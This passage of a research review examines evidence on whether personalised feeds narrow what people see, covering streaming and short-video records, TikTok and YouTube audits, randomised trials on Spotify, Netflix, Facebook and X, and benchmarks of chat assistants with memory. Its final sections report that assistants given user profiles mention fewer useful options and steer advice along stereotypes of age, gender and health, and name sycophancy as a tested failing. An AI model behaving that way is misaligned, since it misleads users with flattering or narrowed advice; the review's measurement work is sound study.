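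A comparison over time is harder to reconcile with it. Between July 2018 and July 2019, subscribers whose listening became more diverse got a larger share of their plays from their own collections and a smaller share from every algorithm-driven source. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell which change caused the other. Recommendations may narrow people's listening, or people may turn to recommendations when they want something familiar and search for music themselves when they want a change. Separating these explanations requires a randomised trial, and Spotify has run one on podcasts.

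Subscribers tended to keep their place on the scale. The correlation between a subscriber's score in one month and the next was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56. This suggests that being a broad or narrow listener is a lasting trait. But because the researchers ranked each person against others who listened about as much, the analysis could not have detected a decline that affected everyone equally.

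The averages also hide differences between listeners. *Follow the guides* (2021) used streaming histories to divide people into four types according to how they used recommendations. It found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener. It also compared the histories with the playlists of popular French radio stations, which usually repeated songs more than people did when streaming but often played less popular artists. Someone who leaves a personalised service for the radio may therefore hear fewer different songs.

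### Short-video records

Short-video apps might seem more likely than film or music services to narrow what people see, because users mostly watch whatever comes next. Sukiennik and colleagues looked for "deep" filter bubbles, their term for narrowing within a broad interest. In such a bubble, a sports fan's feed would go from many sports to football, then to a single club.

Their records covered 400,000 people who joined a Chinese app on the same day and watched 400 million videos over the following year. The app sorted videos into 58 broad categories, 326 middle ones and just over 500 fine ones. Contrary to the football example, people watched videos from fewer broad categories towards the end of the year, but from a wider range of middle ones. In the paper's illustration, a newcomer who likes games, films and music ends the year watching mostly game videos, but these cover four or five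 genres of game.

Lighter use late in the year could explain some of this. The totals work out at 1,000 videos per person, or about 19 a week, so watching fewer would have cut weekly coverage. But it should also have cut coverage of the middle categories, which rose, so lighter use can't be the whole explanation.

The paper's other findings need more caution. Younger people and men covered fewer categories, yet Sukiennik and colleagues recommend protecting women in their conclusion. They also suspect that the app relies too heavily on likes, follows, shares and comments. Their reason is that the share of people in a bubble fell for most of the year when measured by videos people simply watched, but showed no lasting fall when measured by videos that drew those responses. But people may be choosier about what they like than about what they watch, which would produce the same pattern however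 much weight the app gave to likes.

*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) applies the same median test to a single week. The share of people in a bubble stayed stable among those who watched at least three videos a day and rose steadily among those who watched fewer. Its authors take this as a sign that keen users don't necessarily have narrow tastes. But someone who watches two videos a day can add at most two categories a day at each level, so they are likely to fall further behind the median as the week goes on. The increase may be due more to how little they watched than to what the app showed them.

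Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, had richer records from fewer people. A hundred TikTok users, nearly all under 35, donated histories that listed the videos TikTok had shown them and when. The researchers used 160 days of each history, or about 36,000 videos per person. They used a model to convert each video's pictures and sound into numbers, then grouped the videos into 100 clusters, such as make-up tutorials, product unboxings and clips from talk shows. To check the clusters, they showed 22 people two sets of videos, one from a single cluster and one from different clusters. The participants picked out the single-cluster set 85 per cent of the time.

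On an average day, TikTok showed each person videos from about 52 clusters, but five clusters accounted for half of the person's viewing time. Over the whole period, the top five accounted for 22 per cent, because the most-watched clusters changed from day to day. A researcher with one day of data would therefore report far more concentration than one with six months of data on the same people.

Part of that difference arises because chance makes short records look more concentrated. If all 100 clusters were equally common, any five would be expected to have 5 per cent of the videos together. But by chance, the five most frequent clusters would have about 11 per cent of 332 videos, the donors' daily average, and about a third of 20 videos. Chance is still unlikely to account for the whole drop from 50 to 22 per cent.

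The relevant figure for an individual filter bubble is the 52 clusters, because they reflect TikTok's choices, and it suggests that the daily selection was fairly broad. The half of viewing time that went to five clusters reflects the person's own choices. Masood and colleagues also found that people's recommendations became more individual over time. Feeds therefore grew less alike, which can happen without any of them becoming narrower.

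The rotation of favourites may happen because TikTok deliberately moves people on before they get bored, or because users' moods change. A record of what happened can't show which. According to Tsinghua University's account of research by Piao, Liu and colleagues (2023), the interaction between people and the algorithm shrinks access from many topics to a few, forming an "information cocoon". By the same account, people who want to get out should give negative feedback on things they would normally approve of and explore at random, though even then they may struggle.

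### Scripted viewers on TikTok

A test account can show how quickly a feed responds to a known interest. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers assigned TikTok accounts an interest in cooking, sports betting or fitness. Each account searched for its topic and watched the first 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the assigned topic made up 89 of the 200 (44.5 per cent) for cooking and for sports betting, and 76 (38 per cent) for fitness.

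A single topic can fill well over a third of a TikTok feed within 200 videos, which is less than a day's viewing for the average donor in the study by Masood and colleagues. Those donors' feeds were much more mixed. Their five favourite clusters together took up half of a day's viewing time, whereas one topic made up nearly half of the test accounts' videos. The categories differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the contrast fits the difference in behaviour. Someone who likes cooking will also stop to watch a dog on a skateboard, which affects what TikTok recommends next, but a scripted account never stops for videos outside its topic.

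*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a test in which some accounts liked cooking and a polarising subject, such as US politics or the theory that the earth is flat, and others liked only the polarising subject. Each condition had eight accounts for each of four subjects. In some cases, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the videos were on anything else, except during two phases of exploration. The pattern was similar but weaker for the flat-earth theory.

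The 80 to 90 per cent covers everything that matched the accounts' interests, while the 44.5 per cent covers a single topic, so the gap does not show that TikTok narrows feeds about twice as much as the other audit found. An account that likes two things can have 45 per cent of its feed on each and reach 90 per cent in total.

Test accounts with two interests did not always get equal shares of each. Cooking and US politics kept steady shares throughout, but cooking dominated in some other pairs, and there were signs that TikTok suppressed some polarising topics over time. If a platform suppresses a topic for everybody, an account interested in it may get a feed that is narrower and further from its views, but personalisation would not be the cause of either change.

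The type of engagement also matters. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat earlier audits. When accounts watched videos on their topic for longer, the effect on their feeds grew steadily. When they liked videos instead, TikTok first offered a wider range of topics, then switched to strong personalisation after about 1,000 videos, which an average data donor would watch in three days. Likes could therefore appear to broaden a feed in an audit that stopped after 200 videos, but to narrow it in a longer one.

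Watching a video twice had only slightly more influence than watching it once. The researchers were more concerned that watching had so much influence at all, because a person can end up with niche material without ever pressing a button. The list of videos someone liked is therefore a poor guide to why their feed has changed.

### Accounts that imitate two real people

Zhao and colleagues tried to make test accounts behave more like people. They recorded two volunteers using their usual video apps over 27 sessions, which covered 1,719 videos. Software extracted each person's habits from the recordings, such as favourite categories and videos they skipped quickly. A language model then interviewed the volunteers about the reasons for these habits and used the answers to write a profile, or persona, of each person. The team trained a second model to predict, from the persona and a video's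 pictures and sound, how long the person would watch and whether they would like, comment on or share the video.

The imitation was rough. Predicted viewing times were off by an average of 5.1 seconds for the first volunteer, who watched a video for 7.8 seconds on average, and by 19.1 seconds for the second, who averaged 21.9. An off-the-shelf model had the same average error for the second volunteer, although its proportional errors were larger. The persona from the interview added little. Removing it but keeping the training raised the proportional error for the first volunteer by only 2.6 per cent.

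To measure narrowing, the team put both agents on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and counted the categories in every run of 50 recommended videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20 per cent for the first agent and by 40 per cent for the second. Zhao and colleagues describe this as narrowing across platforms, but they report the decline only for Bilibili. They also ran no neutral account for comparison, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually varied first selection that Bilibili gives every newcomer. The count also fell more for the agent whose predictions were less accurate.

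They did measure escape on three platforms. A higher score means that the feed changed more when the agent reversed its habits:

| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Second agent | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Even an unchanged feed would score above zero, because two samples of videos always differ a little. If the 400 videos in each phase fell into about 100 equally common categories, chance alone would produce a score of roughly 0.1. The second agent's feed on Douyin may therefore have hardly responded.

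For the first agent on Bilibili, which had the highest score, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of videos after the reversal, while music performances and concerts appeared among the leading categories. The largest category had a smaller share than before, but the feed as a whole was about as concentrated, with the ten most common categories making up 50.5 per cent of it before the reversal and 51 per cent afterwards.

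### Following a person, then following YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined records with test accounts. They selected 125 YouTube viewing histories from the browsing data of a representative panel of 87,988 Americans. Thirty-two were almost entirely centrist, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right material. Far-right histories made up only about 1 per cent of the wider sample, so the researchers deliberately included more of them than a random selection would have.

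For each real person's watch history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random and one picked from the homepage at random. Any difference between the first account and the others shows the effect of the person's own choices beyond YouTube's recommendations.

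The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty would widen it by roughly one standard deviation (0.08 on this scale). The team found similar results for viewers on the far left.

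YouTube did personalise its recommendations by politics. In the team's experiment on forgetting times, the sidebar stayed almost as partisan as before for accounts that kept watching far-right videos, and became moderate only for those that switched. But the recommendations were less partisan than the videos the viewer watched.

Both can be true, as in the nurse's case. Suppose 45 per cent of the housing clips in an unpersonalised feed support rent control, compared with 70 per cent of those in her feed and 85 per cent of those she finds herself. Personalisation has moved her feed 25 percentage points towards her view, but the feed is still 15 points less one-sided than her own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the second difference. She could use it to judge whether she would see a more balanced mix by choosing alone, but not to judge how far personalisation has moved her feed.

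YouTube may have recommended many of the videos in the original history, so even the person's own choices do not purely reflect their preferences. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop records. Their results cannot be applied to the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of harmful material. A more important limit for this report is that they measured the politics of the videos but not the range of subjects, so an account could move from extreme to moderate videos while still seeing only videos about immigration.

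### Measure, period and platform

The choice of measure can produce conflicting findings about a single platform, as it did in the year of short-video records and in the TikTok donations. So not all the conflicting findings can be explained by some platforms creating filter bubbles and others not.

The period can do the same, and its starting point matters as much as its length. The feeds of Zhao and colleagues' new Bilibili accounts narrowed within 800 videos, less than three days' viewing at the TikTok donors' pace. In the 2022 Kuaishou study, real newcomers saw a growing range for about two months before it began to fall. The two studies differ in their viewers as well as their platforms. A real newcomer finds subjects they didn't know they would enjoy, and the app widens the feed in response. An agent trained on old recordings brings fixed tastes to a new account, which gives the system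 fewer new interests to respond to. Test accounts may therefore exaggerate early narrowing, while records that begin after several months, like those from MovieLens, miss the early period.

Differences between platforms are harder to establish because few researchers apply one method to several services. Zhao and colleagues applied theirs to three platforms, but their two agents' escape scores differed by 0.17 on Douyin, while the first agent's scores differed by at most 0.07 across the three platforms. These scores are therefore not enough to separate the platform's effect from the viewer's.

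Platforms also change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated an earlier comparison and found that following accounts had less influence on the feed than before. It suggests that TikTok may now explore more with new users. It also found that earlier audits were generally hard to reproduce and that their results soon went out of date. Masood and colleagues finished collecting their data before TikTok's American business changed hands and introduced new terms of service in January 2026, so even their recent figures may not describe the current feed.

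## What randomised experiments on feeds found

MovieLens users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have had broader tastes from the start. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign each person a feed at random.

Suppose that curious people watch films from eight genres a year and everyone else from four, regardless of what a recommender suggests. If 70 per cent of the people who follow recommendations are curious, compared with 40 per cent of those who ignore them, the followers average 6.8 genres and the others 5.6. The recommender seems to have added 1.2 genres to people's average, although it had no effect. If a coin toss decides who gets recommendations, both groups will have about the same share of curious people and so about the same average. A difference too large to be chance must then come from the recommendations.

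People in these experiments still choose what to watch, and random assignment makes the groups' tastes alike only on average. The experiments can therefore show the average effect of a feed, but not whether a particular person would have seen more without it. Researchers have used them to study both the range of what people consume and what they come to believe.

### Podcasts on Spotify

The trial in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz and colleagues, measured each person's range directly. It ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among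 people of the same gender, age band and country, so the baseline was also personalised, but less so.

The personalised suggestions increased podcast plays per person by 28.9 per cent (margin of error 3.8 points). Among people who played at least one podcast, the personalised group listened to a less varied mix of categories, with entropy 11.5 per cent lower (margin of error 1.1 points).

The entropy figure compares groups of listeners that aren't equivalent, because personalisation also attracted people who would have ignored the popular podcasts and who may have had narrower tastes. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either set of suggestions. For them, entropy fell by 0.070, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.062 to 0.076. The entropy is calculated with natural logarithms,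 so the fall is equivalent to about 7 per cent fewer effective categories. The estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe what a listener would have done in the other group.

Listeners also became less alike. Collective diversity, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 6 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.753. Personalisation had narrowed individuals' listening while spreading them across different parts of the catalogue.

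Spotify's labels may account for some of the individual narrowing. A podcast can belong to several categories, and the researchers divided each play equally among them. Someone who plays one podcast labelled both comedy and true crime therefore has an entropy of 0.69, while someone who plays three podcasts labelled only comedy has an entropy of zero. If the personalised podcasts had fewer labels, entropy would fall even if nobody's listening became more repetitive. The researchers could not tell how much this affected the result. Among people who would have listened anyway, those in the personalised group played slightly fewer podcasts, which could also lower their entropy.

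The trial left out most of the feedback loop because Spotify chose the suggestions in advance and did not update them, and the row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast. The trial therefore measured the effect of one personalised selection, and repeated selections could have a larger or smaller effect.

Even so, the difference also appeared outside the row of suggestions. In the personalised group, entropy was 17.7 per cent lower for podcasts people started from the home screen and 3.3 per cent lower for those they found elsewhere in the app, such as through search. Personalised suggestions may have influenced what people looked for on their own, although these figures again cover only people who listened.

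### Films, news and shopping

A larger trial on Netflix seems to show the opposite. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement the company released. The improvements raised plays per person by 0.62 per cent and the number of different titles per person by 1.2 per cent. Across all users, plays shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

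In the model by Jiang and colleagues, better prediction concentrated a feed on fewer items. In a trial on Netflix, about two months of improvements to personalisation slightly increased the number of titles people watched. The study did not measure genres, so subscribers may have watched more titles without watching a wider range of subjects, such as eleven crime dramas instead of ten. Both groups had personalised feeds, so the trial tested better personalisation rather than personalisation itself. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project.

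*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a model of Netflix viewing, checked against a randomised experiment, to estimate the effect of removing personalisation. Recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and barely increase the diversity of consumption. Recommending popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 per cent and make consumption much less diverse. These estimates are for diversity across all viewers combined, so they don't contradict the Spotify trial, in which a list of popular podcasts reduced collective diversity but increased the variety each listener heard.

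*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* summarises two earlier field experiments that had different results for individuals. On a news site, Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalisation reduced the range each person read, even in sections that were not personalised. In a retail trial, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that recommendations left each person's range unchanged or slightly wider, while the range across all shoppers fell. For example, if four people each buy a different item, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then leads all four to buy both A and B, each person's range rises from one item to two, while the group's falls from four to two.

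The retail researchers counted products and Spotify's researchers counted categories, which may partly explain why their results differed. The algorithms and settings also differed. The trials show that personalisation can narrow what one person consumes, but does not do so in every case.

### Three experiments on political attitudes

Three recent trials used very different treatments to test whether a one-sided feed changes its user's beliefs. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) altered real feeds with Meta's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked independently of the company and paid people to use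 one of X's two feeds.

| Study | People, all in the United States | Treatment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6,044 in the three main experiments | Suggested videos leaned towards one side instead of being balanced | 23 minutes on average |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | Facebook gave a lower rank to everything from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups | Three months around the 2020 election |
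| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users of X | Personalised feed or chronological feed | Seven weeks on average in summer 2023 |

On the copy of YouTube, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of four real YouTube videos. Two videos in each list took the same side as the video they had just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. The researchers scored attitudes on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

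The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Attitudes mostly showed no detectable change, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives by 0.03 in a conservative direction and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In a fourth experiment, 1,032 recruits saw fixed sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect.

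The slanted lists were a weak imitation of a personalised feed, because they depended on the last video watched rather than on the person's history. If someone picks at random, the share of videos on the same side as the opening one falls, on average, from 75 per cent in the first list to 62.5 per cent in the second, 56 per cent in the third and 53 per cent in the fourth. After someone picks one video from the opposing side, most of the next list takes that side too, whereas a feed with a long record of the person would probably change less.

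On Facebook, like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the control group. Sources with opposing politics filled about two-fifths of the freed space, and sources without a clear leaning filled the rest.

The researchers then surveyed participants on eight main outcomes, including ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). The eighth, on voting and views of candidates, was 0.056. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight outcomes.

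The treatment removed many posts, but probably few political ones. The average treated user saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, 51 fewer than the average control user. Political content made up about 7 per cent of what the median American Facebook user saw. If the same share of the missing posts was political, the treatment removed fewer than four political posts from like-minded sources a day. Treated users were also more likely to react to the posts from like-minded sources that they still saw. In an ordinary feed, those reactions would count in favour of showing them more such posts.

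Before Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X, 3,759 participants used the personalised feed and 1,206 used the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed regardless of which they had used before, so they could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching from a chronological feed to a personalised one moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. Switching from the personalised feed to the chronological one had no significant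 effect on any of these attitudes.

This result is evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but poor evidence of convergence. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to people on both sides. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the personalised one, so personalisation moved the mix slightly away from their own views. The change in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The results for posts by political activists were closer to convergence, because the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side.

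### Why unchanged attitudes do not mean an unchanged range

On X, too, a feed can change a great deal while its user's opinions stay the same. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological feed and in the personalised one. News outlets supplied 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the personalised feed. The share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4 to 51.6 per cent and the share from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent, while official and other accounts each supplied about 5 per cent of both feeds.

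On these figures, the effective number of account types is 3.8 in the chronological feed and 3.4 in the personalised one. Five account types are a crude substitute for topics, and the figures combine many people's feeds, so the difference is only weak evidence that individual feeds narrow. But people who switched the algorithm off saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, so surveying attitudes alone would not have revealed the difference in what they saw.

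The YouTube experiments cannot show whether feeds narrow the range of topics a person sees, because every video in a given experiment was about the same issue. The slanted lists changed the balance of opinion on that issue.

Many cases of narrowing involve no political attitude that could be measured. If the brother's video feed stops showing cookery, travel and local politics, his views on immigration may stay the same, but the loss still matters because he no longer hears about those recipes, places and council decisions. Even when the missing material is political, he may meet the same arguments elsewhere, or have opinions too settled for a few more posts to change.

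### Can a short experiment test years of personalisation?

The main objection to these trials is that most participants had already used personalised feeds for years. A few weeks without personalisation may not undo the effects of those years, and a few minutes of slanted videos cannot reproduce them.

The results from X support the first part of this objection. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Switching it off does not undo those follows, so these accounts also supplied posts to their chronological feeds. After the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points).

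An earlier study, as Gauthier and colleagues describe it, replaced personalised Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 election. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on attitudes or polarisation. Participants may have kept following most of the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, which could explain the lack of effect.

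The difference between switching the personalised feed on and switching it off may also reflect who was using each feed beforehand. The personalised feed was X's default, so people who used the chronological one had usually chosen it deliberately, and they may respond differently to new material. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

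Liu and colleagues answer the second part of the objection by reviewing ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published their study. The median exposure was 101 seconds. Some experiments that short have changed opinions on subjects as divisive as immigration, so 23 minutes should be enough to detect an effect of similar size. They also detected an effect of the opening video on moderates, which suggests that their method was sensitive enough. Nyhan and colleagues report that the effect of their treatment did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook. But people who joined two years ago and ten years ago would also respond alike if most of the influence occurs in the first few months.

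These replies show that short trials can detect some effects but cannot show whether small effects build up. Suppose each session with a slanted feed moves someone's attitude by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for the YouTube experiments to detect. If every shift lasts, twenty sessions add up to 0.10, more than any change the slanted lists produced. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the total never exceeds 0.01. A one-session experiment cannot tell these cases apart. Liu and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

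A trial's results also depend on which outcome it measures. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its account of the X trial that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

A feed can change quickly and stay changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to encourage people to go to bed. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

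Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had previously shown some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign unintentionally tested people's interest in this content, and their reactions changed what the system recommended later. A week can therefore be long enough to study how a feed learns, if the system keeps learning during the trial and the researchers keep measuring afterwards. Spotify's suggestions and the lists on the copy of YouTube were fixed, so those experiments could not show this learning. The celebrity study did not establish whether people's feeds became broader or narrower overall.

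### Letting people adjust their own feed

If a system's inferences narrow a feed, one possible remedy is to let people see and correct those inferences. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with 102 American voters in late 2021. Each participant answered questions about eleven political topics, then rated 30 recommended news articles in a session of about an hour.

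Half of them could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had two sliders for each topic. One showed how much of the selection the topic took up, and the other showed the average political position of its articles, from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative). Moving a slider changed the person's profile, which counted for 60 per cent of each article's ranking score. These sliders come close to the controls Negroponte imagined for the Daily Me.

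The effect of the sliders depended on how extreme people's initial news selection was, measured by its average distance from the political centre on a scale from 0 to 2. Among people whose initial selection was moderately or highly extreme, those with sliders reduced this distance by about 0.4, while those without them changed it little. Some people used the extra control to get more partisan news. Among people who started closest to the centre, the average distance rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them.

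The sliders did not preserve variety. The diversity score (normalised entropy) of political positions in each person's top 200 articles fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without them. One reason may be that the political slider controlled only the average position of the articles. If all 200 articles are neutral, the average is zero and the diversity score is 0. If 100 come from each extreme, the average is also zero but the score is 0.43, and an equal number from each of the five positions scores 1. Someone who moves the slider to the centre wanting a mixture of views may get only neutral articles.

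The comparisons between the two groups are tentative because there were so few participants, and none passes the paper's stricter threshold for multiple tests. The fall in diversity within each group passes that threshold, but the study had no group without personalisation, so it is unclear how much of the fall the system caused.

Other attempts to change feeds have had mixed results. Google's live test of suggestions on new topics barely widened the range of topics people engaged with. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe a study by Haroon and colleagues that combined automated accounts with an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges increased the amount of balanced news people watched and made their viewing less one-sided, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues describe an experiment on X in which another team used a browser extension to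 move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This affected hostility between the parties, but it changed the tone of what people saw rather than the range of topics.

In the news experiment, a simple chart did more than the sliders to make people aware that their selection of articles was narrow. After the session, both groups agreed to a similar extent that they had seen diverse political perspectives, even though the group with sliders could inspect the system's settings throughout. The researchers then showed the group without sliders a chart of the political positions of the articles they had received. When asked the same question again, these participants agreed substantially less.

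## Controlled tests of assistants with memory

Researchers can count the items in a feed, but an assistant gives a single answer, which may change each time because a language model generates text partly at random. To test for narrowing, researchers ask the same open question many times, with and without information about the user, and count the distinct options that come up.

Controlled tests need a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of models without memory, proposed a rule called functional equivalence. Two answers differ only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A one-line recommendation of the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid and three paragraphs praising the same car are equivalent, while a recommendation of a Honda Civic is different.

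The results show that the models give a narrow range of answers even without personalisation. When asked each question ten times, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o named the RAV4 Hybrid in all five published answers, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Memory can therefore either remove options from an already small range or add ones the model would not normally mention.

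### Fifty personas and a hundred requests for advice

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models with a benchmark called PRISK, which covers narrowing, irrelevant personal references and sycophancy. Its narrowing test is the most detailed test so far of what an assistant leaves out.

The researchers paired 50 personas with 100 requests for advice, which made 5,000 combinations. Each persona had a profile of ten attributes, including age, gender, occupation, finances, health, mood and a stated preference. For each question, the researchers pooled the options from all the personas' answers and merged duplicates, which left about 20 options on average. A language model then marked the options that would be useful to each persona. The researchers sampled each answer 20 times and calculated three measures:

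- The coverage rate is the number of options the model recommended, divided by the number in the pool.
- Useful-item recall is the number of useful options it recommended, divided by the number of useful options in the pool.
- The relative coverage rate is the number of options it recommended, divided by the number it recommended without any user information.

In one published example, the pool had 39 options, of which 23 were useful to the persona. Given the profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended 10 options, 9 of them useful. Its coverage rate was 26 per cent (10 of 39) and its useful-item recall was 39 per cent (9 of 23). Without the profile, it recommended 12 options, so its relative coverage rate was 0.83 (10 ÷ 12).

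The main results use useful-item recall. The models answered with no user information, with the profile, with memories retrieved from invented past conversations, and with both:

| Useful-item recall (%) | No user information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
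| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 13 models | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |

Adding a profile reduced the share of useful options GPT-5.4 mentioned from about seven in eight to about one in three. All 13 models mentioned a smaller share in every personalised condition, and on average the profile reduced it more than the memories did. With both, the average share fell from 81.3 to 39.6 per cent. The paper reports this as a loss of 41.7 per cent, but it is a drop of 41.7 percentage points, which is a relative loss of 51 per cent.

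The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a separate test of how many memories to retrieve, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 62.5 per cent with a profile and three memories, but only 30.6 per cent in the main test under what appear to be the same conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.4 per cent in the separate test and 46.9 per cent in the main one. In a statistical analysis of 200 question-and-persona pairs, the estimated effect of a profile was only about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 38 points in the table. Wang and colleagues do not explain these gaps.

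Chance also affects individual comparisons. For one question with 13 options in its pool, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended between five and nine of them in different runs without a profile. A persona who got six options therefore has a relative coverage rate of 1.2 against the lowest baseline and 0.67 against the highest. Averages over thousands of pairs even out this variation, but a claim about any single persona requires several unpersonalised runs, as it does with feeds.

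### Who lost which options

Wang and colleagues examined one question closely to find out whether the missing options depended on the kind of person asking. The question was about common types of side income and had a pool of 42 options.

Personas aged 22 or under more often got online surveys, small digital tasks and virtual assistant work, and less often got professional work or options with room to grow. Female personas more often got selling crafts and freelance photography, and less often got higher-level career options. Personas in poor physical health were less likely to get well-paid options such as consulting.

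The last of these is hard to defend as tailoring. The benchmark's own instructions to its judge give consulting as an example of something still reasonable for a person with a physical illness. There is also no obvious reason why a woman who asks about side income should hear more about crafts.

But the pattern comes from one question and a few dozen personas. With 42 options and the 5 per cent significance threshold the researchers used, an attribute with no effect could produce about two apparent differences by chance. The analysis is good evidence that profiles can steer advice along stereotyped lines, but it gives only a weak indication of how often this happens.

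For this question and another about stress at work, the researchers counted the options given to 20 personas per question. In 33 of the 40 cases, the persona got fewer options than the unpersonalised answer contained. A teenage musician got 13 per cent as many.

### Preferences from real conversations

PRISK gives the model a complete profile, which few real assistants have, and memories that another model invented. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead runs two public collections of real chatbot conversations through functioning memory systems.

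A language model extracted a lasting preference from each conversation, and other models checked it against what the user had written. Another model then wrote a question about the same category in a different setting, without seeing the preference. For example, if a user likes to write a certain kind of cloud software in Python, the question might be which programming language to teach in an introductory school class. Python is a possible answer, but so are several other languages, and the user's habit is a weak reason to choose it.

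The researchers kept only questions that got varied answers without memory. Five trial answers had to include at least three different ones, with none given more than twice (an entropy above 1.4 bits). They then shuffled each source conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones to imitate a longer history. This produced 1,000 cases, and six models answered each question ten times per condition.

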